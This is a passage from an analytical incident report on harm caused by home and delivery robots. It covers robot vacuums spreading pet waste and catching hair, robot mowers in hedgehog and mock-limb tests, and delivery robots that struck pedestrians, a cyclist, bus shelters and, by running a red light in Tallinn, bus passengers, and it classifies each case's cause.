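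Owners like to run vacuums at night, but Lanctot points out that ordinary cameras do not work well in the dark, so the j7+ has a small light. Other models add infrared sensors, which are more dependable in dim rooms.

At launch, the j7+ could not recognise shoes or socks, which were added in a later update. Detecting waste also does not prevent a robot from catching hair, feet or small animals, as other home robots have done.

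A more general safeguard would be to check whether the robot is making the floor dirtier, which is closer to what the owner cares about than whether it avoids a growing list of objects. A second camera at the back could compare the floor behind the robot with the floor in front and stop the run if the floor behind was dirtier. It would react only after the first smear, but it might cut a 25-foot trail to one foot without having to identify the substance. Colour changes from damp floors or brushed carpet could cause false alarms.

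### Perception failure or incomplete goal

Newton's incident can reasonably be called a perception failure. The Roomba's sensors were working but did not detect the pile, and a full event log would presumably contain no record of an object there. iRobot later solved the problem with a camera, which also supports this classification.

An incomplete goal is a better explanation, because a correct picture of the scene would not have prevented the harm. Even if Newton's Roomba had been given an accurate description of the pile as soft, low enough to drive over, at a certain point on the rug, and made of dog waste, it would still have driven over it. The robot has rules for obstacles and drops but none for waste, and it cleans everything its rules don't cover.

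For the Roomba, an obstacle is something that blocks its way, and the pile did not. If an investigator labelled the pile as an obstacle, the robot would go round it, but the label would be adding the missing rule to avoid pet waste, not correcting the data. By contrast, a robot that hits a glass wall already has a rule against driving into walls and only needs to detect the glass.

The j7+ has software that recognises pet waste and an instruction to avoid it. Recognition alone would not have stopped Newton's robot from spreading the waste across his floor.

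Saisubramanian and colleagues use "incomplete knowledge" to cover both what the robot does not know about the room and what it does not know about people's preferences, so they do not need to choose between the two. Their example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians fits the second kind more clearly, since the car could detect the puddle and still drive through it at speed. The Roomba lacked both kinds of knowledge. This report does not classify the case as a perception failure, because knowledge of the room alone would not have saved the rug. That reasoning rests on a thought experiment, however, and a reader who counts every undetected object as a perception failure would classify the case as one.

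The floor was clean when Newton set the schedule, and he gave no command after the puppy's accident, so he did not make an operator error. The schedule contributed because the robot ran when nobody was awake to stop it. The robot's lack of a sensor for waste also contributed.

The evidence for the cause is strong because iRobot acknowledged that the problem was common and that its robots had no system to prevent it. Nobody appears to have examined Newton's robot, but a defect in that one machine would not explain why so many others also spread pet waste. iRobot never said how many did, so this report counts them as a single case.

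## Home robots that ran over hair, feet and small animals

A robot vacuum that picks up whatever is on the floor can also suck in the hair of someone lying there. In early 2015, this happened to a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, whom CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) calls Mrs Ryu. She had lain down for a nap on the floor, a common practice in South Korea, while her robot vacuum was running, and it began sucking in the ends of her hair.

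Ryu told the broadcaster MBC that she looked for the power switch, but the machine kept running and her head began to hurt badly. She called the emergency services from the floor. One of the four firefighters who came said that so much hair had gone in that they could not dismantle the vacuum without proper equipment. The Register's *Robot vacuum cleaner EATS WOMAN* (2015) puts the length of hair sucked in at 5 centimetres. Ryu lost some hair but was otherwise fine.

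TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) dates the incident to 3 January, but CBS News dates the fire station's photograph of the rescue to 3 February, which better fits the burst of coverage a week later. TimesLIVE also reports that the vacuum stopped after a minute, perhaps because the hair had jammed it. Crowe's *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (2015) first called the vacuum a Roomba, then added iRobot's statement that it was not one of the company's models. Nobody seems to have named the maker.

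In Ryu's case, an incomplete goal is a more likely cause than the misread situation CBS News describes, in which the machine "mistook her hair for some filth". The reason is the same as with pet waste. Ryu's head may have counted as an obstacle, but her hair lay on the floor beyond it, and picking up hair is part of a vacuum's job. Even if the robot had correctly identified the hair as a sleeping woman's, it would still have sucked it up, because its task had no rule about hair attached to a person.

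The evidence for this cause is weak. The Register found no sign that the vacuum had done anything except follow its programming, but without the vacuum's model or a log, we can only reasonably infer that it worked as programmed. According to The Register, Ryu had forgotten that the vacuum was due to run. This contributed to the incident, as did a power switch that a person caught by the hair could not find.

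### Injuries and recalls of robot mowers

Robot mowers also drive over low things, and they have spinning blades, but well-documented injuries to people are hard to find. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, CPSC (2008), reported one in a recall notice for about 530 LawnBott mowers (models LB2000, LB2100, LB3000 and LB3200). Their blades kept turning when someone lifted the mower, and a gap at the side could let a foot past the shield. One customer lifted a mower and suffered minor cuts.

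The cause of that injury is undetermined. A single broken part is unlikely to explain it, since the defect affected four models. The notice is compatible with two explanations. The design may have had no rule to stop the blades when the robot was lifted, which would be an incomplete goal, or its lift sensor may have failed to register the movement, which would be a perception failure.

Children hurt by mowers are mostly hurt by mowers that aren't robots. *Lawnmowers cause children serious injuries of the extremities requiring surgical treatment* (Koskimäki and Sinikumpu, 2026) reports ten patients under 13 who had such injuries at a Finnish university hospital between 2009 and 2023. Ride-on mowers caused eight of the injuries, so robots and all other types together caused at most two. However, a study of surgical patients would miss small cuts, and some owners presumably keep children and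 pets off the lawn while the mower runs, as they are told to by instructions such as Biltema's *Clarification concerning Robot lawnmower LMR24, 17-380* (2018).

A more recent recall concerns a robotic mower's obstacle sensor. *Honda Miimo Robotic Lawn Mower*, a notice from Britain's product safety regulator, OPSS, covers seven ranges of serial numbers in the HRM1000, HRM1500, HRM2500 and HRM4000 families. After repeated contact with obstacles, the shaft that holds the sensor can stick, and the mower may then fail to detect obstacles. The fault is mechanical, and the collisions the sensor relies on to detect obstacles also wear it out. The parallel French alert, which the compliance site Certifico reprints, carries a 2024 number. Neither notice reports an injury, so the recall provides no case to code.

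Other recalls concern fire. Husqvarna's Automower 435X AWD and 535 AWD, which could overstress their batteries while charging, were recalled in October 2021, according to the British government notice *Product Recall* (2021). Electrical Safety First (2022) counts five fires. STIHL recalled about 2,700 docking stations in March 2023 because their circuit boards could short-circuit when damp, according to CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023). These are also mechanical faults, but they fall outside the definition of an incident because neither the robot's movement nor its contact caused the damage.

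### Tests with mock limbs and dead hedgehogs

Stiftung Warentest, the leading German consumer-testing organisation, has repeatedly run mowers at artificial limbs. In its 2018 test all eight mowers recognised standing children as obstacles, but two drove over the dummy feet of crawling ones, according to The Star (2018). Fraunhofer's *Robotic lawn mowers*, apparently describing the same test, adds that no mower stopped for a replica of a child's hand. (The Star's photo caption has only two running over fingers, so the accounts conflict on this point.)

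*Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* (Jungfer, 2024) reports that in 2024 seven of eight mowers met the European standard for protecting children's feet, but Stiftung Warentest applied stricter tests and rated none of them "good".

In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) tested what 18 models of robotic mower could detect by driving them at hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. The carcasses ranged from under 200 grams to about 1.1 kilograms and were divided into four weight classes. The researchers tested each model on every weight class in three positions, with the hedgehog on its side with its back to the mower, on its side with its belly to the mower, and upright facing it. That made 12 tests per model and 216 in all.

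No mower turned away before contact, not even those with ultrasonic sensors or a camera. None detected the smallest animals, but in 36 of the 54 tests with them, the animals were low enough for the blades to pass over without visible injury. In the remaining 180 tests, which included animals of all sizes, the mower nudged or pushed the carcass and then turned away 107 times, drove onto it without breaking the skin 28 times, and cut it 45 times. The wounds ranged from small punctures to a partial decapitation.

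Results varied widely between models. The Gardena Sileno Life turned away after contact in all ten of its counted tests. Honda's Miimo HRM 3000, which is not on the British recall list, drove onto the carcass in all nine of its tests and cut it in eight.

*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) describes a second round of tests, with 19 mower models and hedgehog carcasses weighing 250 to 600 grams. This time the researchers placed the carcasses in six positions, chosen with the help of *Facing Danger*, a study of how live hedgehogs react to a disarmed mower. One mower turned away before contact, but when the researchers repeated the test, it drove onto the carcass. They suspect that it turned away the first time because it had detected something larger in the background, such as their camera.

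The risk of a cut rose with the animal's height up to about 7 centimetres and then fell, while the animal's position made no clear difference. Most of these tests took place at Husqvarna's headquarters, and only Husqvarna and STIHL agreed to supply machines, so an independent repeat would be useful. The central finding is unfavourable to Husqvarna, though, because its own mowers also had to touch the animals to detect them.

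Carcass tests cannot show how often mowers hit live animals. Berger (2023), in *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany*, collected reports of 370 hedgehogs with cuts, at least 47% of which died. String trimmers cause such wounds too, and the reports rarely show which tool caused the injury. Berger notes that German noise rules bar the use of other powered garden tools on Sundays, yet injuries did not fall on that day. This may point to robotic mowers, but the differences between days of the week were not statistically significant, and people who spend Sunday in the garden probably find more injured animals.

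### Why touch comes too late

Most of the mowers in these tests detected obstacles with a collision sensor or by monitoring the current in the wheel motors. A collision sensor typically registers when something pushes the mower's cover out of place. The motor current rises when the mower pushes against something that doesn't give way.

Both methods need the obstacle to push back. An object of mass m lying on grass can resist with a force of at most

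F = μmg

before it slides, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.6, a 200-gram hedgehog can push back with about 1.2 newtons and a 1-kilogram one with about 5.9. A standing child who weighs 15 kilograms, with half of that on each foot, can manage about 44. These values are illustrative, but they show the problem. A mower sensitive enough to stop at 1 newton would probably also stop for thick grass. Soft bodies make it worse, because they compress before they push.

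The cover's lower edge also has to clear the grass, so it passes over anything lower. A crawling child's foot lies flat and bears little weight, which would explain why some mowers that stopped for a standing child ran over a crawling child's foot. The danger at 7 centimetres probably has a similar explanation. In the 2023 tests the blades turned between 3.5 and 6.7 centimetres above the ground. A much lower animal would pass beneath them and a much taller one would push the cover, but the blades would hit an animal of medium height.

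If the mower climbs onto something, a lift or tilt sensor should stop the blades. Byggahus' *Fem faror med robotgräsklippare*, a Swedish guide to mower hazards, warns that a foot, paw or hedgehog is usually too small to tilt the machine far enough. The blades also take time to stop. Rasmussen and colleagues found that they stopped within seconds of contact, and Husqvarna told them that its mowers travel at up to 39 metres a minute. At that speed, a mower moves 65 centimetres in one second, more than twice the length of a large hedgehog.

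Pivoting blades and skid plates can protect animals without the mower having to detect them. Pivoting blades fold back when they hit something harder than grass, and a skid plate under the blades keeps objects away from them. In the 2021 tests, fixed blades cut the carcass 27 times out of 50 and pivoting blades 18 times out of 130. Mowers with skid plates cut it once in 38 tests.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because all four models with skid plates were Husqvarnas, so something else about the brand could explain their good results. The 2021 analysis also treated repeated tests of the same mower as independent. It found more cuts among mowers with a collision sensor than among those that monitored motor current, but three models caused 23 of those 31 cuts. The 2023 analysis allowed for differences between models and found no clear effect of any technical feature. But it included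 only two models with fixed blades, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of pivoting blades.

Until a mower that relies on touch hits something, its sensor readings are the same as on an empty lawn. It therefore can't slow down for a small object in the grass as a person would, and its designers can only make the contact gentler. If such a mower cut a child's hand, the cause would usually be a perception failure, since the mower already has a rule to turn away from obstacles. This differs from the case of Ryu's vacuum, where the cause was an incomplete goal.

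### Detection at a distance

The early results show that adding a distance sensor is not enough. In the 2023 tests, one mower had radar and several had ultrasonic sensors, but none reliably avoided contact. Fraunhofer IMS's *Robotic lawn mowers with highly advanced sensors* proposed lidar instead, which would capture the whole surroundings with a single pulse of light so that the mower could shut down when a child came near.

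Mowers have improved since then, though unevenly. Digitec's *Robot mower tested* (2025) summarises a German magazine's test of eight models that navigate by satellite, camera or laser without a boundary wire; one failed on safety. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a motion by the Greens in the German parliament, cites another 2025 test in which none of five models reliably avoided hedgehogs. The Greens add that newer models do much better, especially those that combine cameras with lasers, which is somewhat more credible because they were arguing for tighter rules.

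At the time of that motion, in May 2026, Germany had no standard test to guide buyers. Rasmussen and colleagues had proposed one that used two sizes of dummy hedgehog, with 60 trials for each. A mower would earn a "safe" label only if it never drove onto a dummy, and it would fail if it cut one even once. The protocol needs so many trials because, as with the vacuums, a few successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability.

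Running mowers only by day would help sooner, because hedgehogs are active mainly at night. Cologne, Leipzig and Munich are among the German cities that have restricted night mowing. Cities cannot easily check what happens in private gardens, so the Greens want manufacturers to block night mowing in the software.

Cameras also make it possible for a mower to cause an accident by misreading what it detects, which a mower that only feels for obstacles cannot do. Husqvarna's *Questions and answers about robotic mower safety* describes a system launched in 2026 that identifies an object and then acts according to its type. Such a mower could detect a child's hand in time to stop, but label it as a leaf and drive on.

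## Delivery robots that struck pedestrians and cyclists

Delivery robots on pavements mostly meet people, so they have to detect them at a distance and keep clear, whereas most robot mowers detect obstacles by touch. On 22 September 2023, a Starship Technologies robot backed into Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, and knocked her down. The company's robots deliver takeaway food on university campuses.

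### Three reversals outside a parking garage

Two cameras recorded the collision, and the footage runs from 8:13:56 to 8:17:10 a.m. The campus police described it in writing, with accounts from the officer who attended, Van Buhler (2023), and an analyst, Jeffrey Nix. Neither account includes times for the individual movements, but together they show the order.

| What the robot did | What was around it |
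|---|---|
| Stopped where the footpath from the garage crosses its own | Perez stood near the garage's gate arms |
| Drove about 4 feet west, stopped abruptly and reversed to where it had started | A car was trying to enter the garage |
| Stayed still | Someone leaving the garage walked past in front of it |
| Set off west again | Perez walked north-east, to cross behind it |
| Reversed abruptly, hit Perez and kept reversing as she fell on her back | No car was entering, and nothing appeared to be in front of it |
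| Drove several feet west, reversed towards her again and stopped short | Perez was still on the ground |
| Waited, then left westwards in starts and stops | A car entering the garage almost hit it |

Perez, then 73, told Van Buhler that she had waited for the robot to pass before she crossed behind it. She had pain in her lower back and trouble walking, and he saw a fresh cut about 4 inches long near her left elbow. She declined an ambulance, and a colleague offered to take her to the campus medical centre. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), she says in her lawsuit she was later found to have a spinal fracture.

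Coverage of the suit describes a worse collision than the footage shows. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises the allegation as the robot ramming her repeatedly while she tried to get up. Nix, who watched the video on the day, wrote that the robot stopped before it could hit her a second time.

A Starship employee asked Van Buhler for Perez's details so that he could offer her the company's insurance information and "promo codes", presumably discounts on food deliveries. Van Buhler did not know whether he could share them and offered to pass the employee's details to Perez's workplace. 404 Media reported the offer a year later in *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 813* wrongly dates the case to 19 September 2024, the day 404 Media published the story.

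### Who was driving

It is not publicly known whether the robot was driving itself when it hit Perez. Van Buhler's description of it as "unmanned" means only that nobody was on board. Starship advertises its robots as 99% autonomous, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026). A remote driver would therefore be unlikely on an average stretch of pavement. But a remote driver is most likely to take over when a robot is having trouble, and this robot had just backed away from a car and then sat still.

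Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer interviewed by KYMA, says Arizona requires a person to monitor these robots remotely and the company to carry at least $100,000 of insurance on each. If he is right, someone should have been monitoring the robot, though not necessarily steering it.

The robot's own recordings would probably settle the question. KYMA reports that Starship gave them to the police, but Van Buhler's report does not confirm this. Starship told him footage would be available about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock, and he wrote that he would follow up when it came.

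If the robot was driving itself, it seems to have reversed the first time under a sensible rule for crossing a garage entrance, returning to the starting point if a car approaches. It may have reversed again under the same rule because it wrongly predicted that another car would turn in. Alternatively, the software may have detected an obstacle that did not exist, or a sensor may have failed. If a person was driving, reversing the robot without checking behind it was an operator error.

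None of these explains why the robot did not detect Perez, who was almost directly behind it. It stopped short of her on the third reversal, which suggests that it could detect a person there, but it may equally have finished backing up by then. Nobody has explained why it reversed, so the cause is undetermined. A broken wheel or motor is unlikely, since the robot drove off afterwards.

### How robots and pedestrians predict each other

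To plan a path among people, a robot has to estimate where they will be over the next few seconds. The simplest method assumes that everyone keeps going as they are. If a person is at position p and moving with velocity v, the predicted position after a time τ is

p(t + τ) = p(t) + vτ

People turn and stop, so the planner adds a margin around them that grows the further ahead it predicts. If the margin starts at 0.4 metres and grows by 0.5 metres per second, its radius two seconds ahead is 1.4 metres, which is enough to block a pavement 2 metres wide. A robot that always stayed outside the full margin would stand still whenever somebody came towards it. Designers therefore have to shrink the margin or shorten the prediction, and the robot then passes people more closely.

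More elaborate software learns from recordings of pedestrians and predicts several possible paths, each with a probability, instead of one future position. For example, it might give a 70% chance that a woman walks straight on and a 30% chance that she turns into a shop. This helps with turns, but less so when the person's next step depends on what the robot does, because the robot must then predict a reaction to a movement it has not yet chosen.

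The robot repeats the whole calculation several times a second. A small change in one estimate can switch its decision from "go" to "stop" and back, which may be why so many of these robots keep stopping and starting.

Perez assumed that the robot would keep moving away from her, a prediction much like the robot's simplest one. This would have been very safe with another pedestrian, because people seldom walk backwards and usually look over their shoulder before they do. A car also gives drivers some warning before it reverses, because it has to stop and change gear, and its white lamps come on. A small electric robot can change direction almost at once, and may show no sign from behind that it is about to.

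Perez also had very little time to get clear. If she crossed half a metre behind the robot at 1.2 metres per second, she would need 0.9 seconds to clear the combined width of the robot and her own body, about 1.1 metres. A robot reversing at 1 metre per second would cover the gap in half a second. These values are illustrative, as neither policeman measured the distances, but any similar values give the same result.

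Reversing is also the easiest movement to make safe. A robot driving forwards may be unable to stop in time when it meets someone, but it has to stop before it reverses and can check the space behind it then. If it cannot see that space, it can turn round, back up at a crawl, or sound a warning first.

### The cyclist in Jersey City

On 22 October 2025, Conor Shannon was cycling home from work in a Jersey City bike lane when he collided with a robot delivering for Uber Eats, according to a Newsweek report in the Miami Herald. He broke his shoulder and injured his head. In News 12 New Jersey's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026), he recalls thinking in mid-air that "these things are really sturdy" before he lost consciousness.

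Sarah Ahern, who saw the crash, says the robot pulled into the street, directly into his path. She then blocked it with her leg while she took photographs, to keep it from turning and finishing its delivery.

Avride, which made the robot, declined to comment on the crash but said that its fleet "is programmed to operate in strict accordance with traffic laws and safety regulations". Uber did not reply to Newsweek. The description of the collision therefore comes from one side, and neither company has contradicted it or explained the robot's behaviour.

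It is less clear whether Shannon has sued. News 12's headline of 11 May 2026 says he is suing, but the article says he has hired a lawyer, Adam Lederman, to sue Uber and Avride. Lederman's firm, Davis, Saperstein & Salomon (2026), wrote on 22 May that Shannon had hired Lederman to pursue claims. On 17 July, Cortright (2026) still described him as planning to sue in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*. He may have filed a complaint since then, but no judgment or settlement appears to be public.

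Lederman told News 12 that this may be the first reported case of a delivery robot seriously injuring someone. But if Perez did fracture her spine, her case came two years earlier.

A cyclist in a bike lane is fairly easy to predict, since bicycles hold their line and cannot stop or turn on the spot, but harder to detect early enough. A rider at 15 miles per hour covers 6.7 metres a second, so a robot that needs three seconds to clear the lane from the kerb has to detect the bicycle at least 20 metres away, perhaps past parked cars, and judge its speed correctly. Either a perception failure or a misread situation could therefore explain the crash.

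A third possibility is that Avride had not programmed the robot to give way to bicycles. The company's statement gives some reason to doubt this, but it describes how Avride programs its fleet and does not describe what this robot did. A remote driver could also have sent the robot into the lane, so the cause is undetermined.

A cyclist in Austin, Texas, had already made a similar accusation. In an amended complaint of 22 September 2025, he wrote that an Avride robot had "negligently crossed into the Plaintiff's path", according to Hoodline's *Austin cyclist sues Avride Inc over collision with autonomous robot* (2025). He is asking for $250,000. This report counts the case as an incident based only on his account, which describes what the robot did but not why, so its cause is undetermined too. Two such accusations within a few weeks justify looking at how Avride's robots enter bike lanes,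 but they are not yet evidence of a common fault.

The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles*, an entry in its catalogue of AI incidents, mentions a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone. The entry's text is AI-generated, and its explanation of why the event belongs in the catalogue discusses humanoid robots instead. The injuries closely resemble Shannon's, so the entry probably does not describe a third cyclist, and it is not counted here as a separate case.

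### A bump from behind in Philadelphia

An Avride delivery robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at 15th and Locust Streets in Philadelphia at about 7:50 one evening in 2026. She kicked it, and "it kept coming at me, like once or twice more," she says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her*. She had a scratch, and walked away when the light changed. It was the first injury or contact of this kind on record with the state's transport department, which requires companies to report incidents within 24 hours.

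This time Avride gave an explanation. It said the robot was "completing a turning maneuver that had already been initiated" when it made "minor contact", and that the company had already taken measures to make similar events less likely.

Gordon-Washington was apparently standing still, waiting for the light. A person standing still is the easiest to predict, so a sudden movement is a poor explanation for the collision. She was wearing dark clothes at dusk, but Avride says its robots have sensors that do not depend on light. Either the robot did not detect her, or it had committed to the turn and did not check again whether the way was clear.

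The cause is undetermined. The robot may have failed to detect her, or it may have completed the turn without responding to its sensors, much like a scripted motion, which is one account of what the chess robot in Moscow did. Avride's wording fits the second explanation slightly better, but a company would probably describe a detection failure in the same way. Neither explanation easily accounts for the robot moving toward her again, unless it resumed the same turn after each contact. Avride fixed the problem promptly, which suggests that it found the fault in the software or its settings rather than in a broken part.

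### Why the fall does more harm than the contact

Gordon-Washington's robot weighed about 150 pounds, or 68 kilograms, as much as many adults. Avride's robots can drive at up to 5 miles per hour (2.24 metres per second), according to techyes.pages.dev's *Avride uber eats jersey city deliveries*. The kinetic energy of such a robot at full speed is

E = ½mv² = ½ × 68 × 2.24² ≈ 170 joules

To stop, it first has to notice the obstacle and apply the brakes, which takes a time t, and then slow down at a rate a. Its stopping distance is

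d = vt + v²/2a

If t is 0.2 seconds and a is 3 metres per second squared, both illustrative values, d is about 1.3 metres. At a slow walking pace of 1 metre per second, d is less than 40 centimetres.

When the robot hits a pedestrian, only part of its energy goes into the blow, because the two then move off together. For a person of mass M the part that goes into the blow is

½ × mM/(m + M) × v²

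For a 70-kilogram pedestrian, the collision energy is about 86 joules at full speed and 17 joules at 1 metre per second. At these energies, a hard plastic edge can bruise or cut someone, but the contact alone is unlikely to cause a fracture.

If the pedestrian falls, her centre of mass drops by about 0.8 metres. That releases 70 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules, more than six times the energy of the full-speed blow and about thirty times that of the slow one. A head that drops freely from 1.5 metres hits the ground at 5.4 metres per second, well over twice the robot's top speed. People usually soften a fall with their arms and knees, so much of this energy does no damage. Someone who falls backwards, as Perez did, has less chance to soften the fall.

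A low robot can also easily make people fall because it strikes the legs, below the centre of mass, and the upper body stays behind. A person can often recover from a shove by taking a quick step, but Perez's robot kept reversing as she fell, pushing her while she would have been trying to regain her balance.

The low speed of these robots is therefore less reassuring than is usually claimed. Halving the speed cuts the energy of the impact to a quarter, but the person's fall releases as much energy as before, so even a slow bump at the knees is not safe for a 73-year-old. A lower speed still helps, mainly because the robot needs less room to stop and the person has more time to step aside.

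When a robot and a cyclist collide, most of the energy comes from the cyclist's motion. An 80-kilogram rider at 15 miles per hour has about 1,800 joules of kinetic energy, more than ten times as much as the robot at top speed, so the robot acts chiefly as a heavy obstacle that appears in the lane. The robot's speed matters because it limits the rider's time to react. At 5 miles per hour, it crosses a 1.5-metre lane in under 0.7 seconds, about as long as a rider needs to start braking.

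### A red light in Tallinn

A delivery robot can make people fall without touching them. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot entered a crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, and standing passengers fell over. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured (Daily Baltic, *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers*, 2026). The bus hit the robot and pushed it across the road, according to Kaper's description of footage from the bus's camera (*Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, 2026).

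Starship's operations chief, Pepe Aaviksoo, said the error happened in the dark and that an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic lights had interfered with the robot's judgement. The pedestrian and vehicle signals were also lined up from the robot's position, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents. The robot seems to have detected the lights but misinterpreted them, perhaps by taking the cars' green light for its own.

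凤凰网 reports that Aaviksoo said the robot's light sensor did not work properly, which sounds like a mechanical fault. But the article is a Chinese summary of an Argentine report on events in Estonia, and "light sensor" could easily be a garbled version of "traffic-light recognition". Starship's response also suggests that the robot misread the traffic light. The company kept all its robots away from the junction during its investigation, which makes much more sense if any of them might make the same mistake than if one had a broken part.

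The case therefore counts as a misread situation, with the billboard advertisement and the alignment of the signals as contributing conditions. The evidence is strong because Starship admitted that its robot got the signal wrong, although the company has an interest in mentioning the billboard. The police had not yet established what happened when the first reports appeared, and their findings could change this classification.

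Aaviksoo's explanation covers why the robot entered the road, but not why it stayed in front of a bus. A careful pedestrian checks for traffic even when they believe the light is green, and the driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching. If the robot detected the bus, it may have wrongly predicted that the bus would stop, which would be a second error after misreading the lights. A rule that made the robot wait for any fast-approaching vehicle, whatever the signal, would have protected the passengers despite the first error.

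### When a remote supervisor steps in

The Tallinn collision also offers rare detail about remote supervision. The transport company complained that the robot had left before the police arrived, and Wilkins reports that it continued on its delivery. Starship disputes that the robot fled. According to 凤凰网, the robot stayed for about ten minutes and then contacted support staff, who moved it off the road. According to The Machine Record, it first moved to a safe spot beside the road and then stayed there for several minutes. The two accounts differ on the order of events, but neither mentions staff involvement before the collision.

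Normally, a delivery robot probably drives itself until it gets stuck or its software is too uncertain to continue, and then it alerts a human operator. The company couldn't save on wages if staff had to watch every robot continuously. This system works well when a robot is waiting at a blocked pavement, but it doesn't help when the software makes an error with high confidence, such as classifying a red light as green, because the robot then sends no alert.

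Even a supervisor who was watching would have little time to stop the robot. If they took two seconds to understand the picture and press stop, a robot moving at 5 miles per hour would travel another 4.5 metres, and farther if the connection lagged. Perez's robot took perhaps half a second to reach her. A legal duty to monitor robots, like the one Kolsrud describes, is therefore weak protection against a sudden reversal, though it may be useful afterwards.

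A human supervisor could do more after a collision. The robots in Arizona and Philadelphia each moved towards the woman again after hitting her, and the one in Jersey City tried to resume its delivery while Shannon lay injured. Either the robots did not detect the contact or they had no rule to stay still after it. A simple accelerometer can detect a knock of this size. The robot could then stop, keep its brakes on and call a supervisor, who would check the cameras before letting it move.

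The rule would need an exception for a robot standing in traffic, as in Tallinn. Kerbs and kicks would also cause a fair number of false alarms, each of which would take the supervisor a few seconds. The rule would not have prevented Perez's fall, but it would have stopped the robot from backing towards her a second time while she was on the ground.

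## Delivery robots that broke bus shelters and stopped on a railway

In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies broke the glass walls of Chicago bus shelters within three days. Two months earlier, a passenger train destroyed a robot that had stopped on a railway in Miami. Nobody was hurt in these collisions. The companies gave a cause for each, which they seldom do when a robot hits a person.

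### Two shelters in three days

On Sunday 22 March, a Serve Robotics robot named Nasir shattered a panel of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town neighbourhood. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* describes security footage of the robot rolling straight into the side panel. A second video shows it edging away with shards falling off its lid. Popular Science dates the crash to Monday instead, and reports that the robot was almost halfway past the shelter when it suddenly veered.

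Serve at first said only that it was reviewing the incident. In April it told the Chicago Sun-Times that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the glass wall at the same time (*Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad*, 2026). In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, called this unusual because when one sensor fails, the others usually catch the failure.

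On Tuesday 24 March, a Coco Robotics robot broke a bus shelter in Old Town. Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, said it was the first time in more than a million miles of deliveries that one of its robots had hit such a structure. Most of those miles were outside Chicago, since Coco and Serve together logged nearly 30,000 miles in the city in 2025. The mileage also doesn't show how many clean glass panels the robots had passed in similar light, which matters more for this kind of collision.

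Hansen later explained in more detail that dull weather had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had decided to steer round one of the shelter's posts and through the shelter. The operator presumably saw the posts but not the glass between them. Hansen said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction", which is consistent with this explanation because working sensors can miss glass.

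GRASP Lab says the first crash happened at about 4 p.m. and the second at 8:30 a.m. It probably swapped the times, because a local businessman said the first crash was in the morning and a news report in the AI Incident Database puts the second at about 4 p.m. It was cloudy both times.

### Why light goes through and sound comes back

A clean pane of glass has almost no visible features. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *GlassGuard* that a camera aimed at one mostly records the scene behind it or reflected in it. Software that estimates distances from the image may therefore measure the distance to a building across the street and treat the space in between as clear. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, told GRASP Lab that dirt and snow make shelters easier to detect in winter, until rain makes the glass transparent again.

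Lidar has a similar problem. When a wave meets a new material head-on, the share of its energy that bounces back is

R = ((Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁))²

For light, Z is the refractive index, which is about 1 for air and 1.5 for glass. Each surface of a pane therefore reflects 4% of the light, and the two together reflect about 8%. *Locating Transparent Objects to Millimetre Accuracy* (2019) gives the same figure. The other 92% passes through, bounces off whatever is behind the pane, and crosses the glass again. The lidar still receives about 85% (0.92²) of the echo it would get without the glass, so it measures the distance to the object behind the pane rather than to the pane.

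The reflected 8% could reveal the pane, but smooth glass reflects like a mirror, so the light returns to the lidar only if the beam hits the glass almost squarely. The return weakens rapidly away from that angle, according to *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans* (2024). In one example from *Locating Transparent Objects to Millimetre Accuracy*, a laser scanner could detect the pane only within a range of 0.25 degrees when a matt wall stood 1 metre behind the glass. From 2 metres away, that is a strip of glass about 9 millimetres wide. A lidar might get one or two points from such a strip, and software that removes stray points as noise could easily delete them.

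Ultrasound works much better. For sound, Z is the acoustic impedance (density times the speed of sound), which is about 400 for air and 14 million for glass in standard units. The same formula gives a reflection of 99.99%. People can hear speech through a window because speech shakes the whole pane, but the pane is too heavy to follow ultrasound, which vibrates tens of thousands of times a second. Much thinner materials also reflect ultrasound. *Saranga* (2026) demonstrated ultrasonic navigation on a course for palm-sized drones with walls of clear plastic film less than 0.02 millimetres thick.

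### Why Serve's ultrasound may have missed the shelter

Serve's robots apparently already had ultrasonic sensors, since Serve Robotics' *Annual Report on Form 10-K* lists lidar, ultrasonics and cameras among the sensors the company uses. Serve has not named the three systems that failed to detect the shelter, but if they were these three, the ultrasonic sensors failed too.

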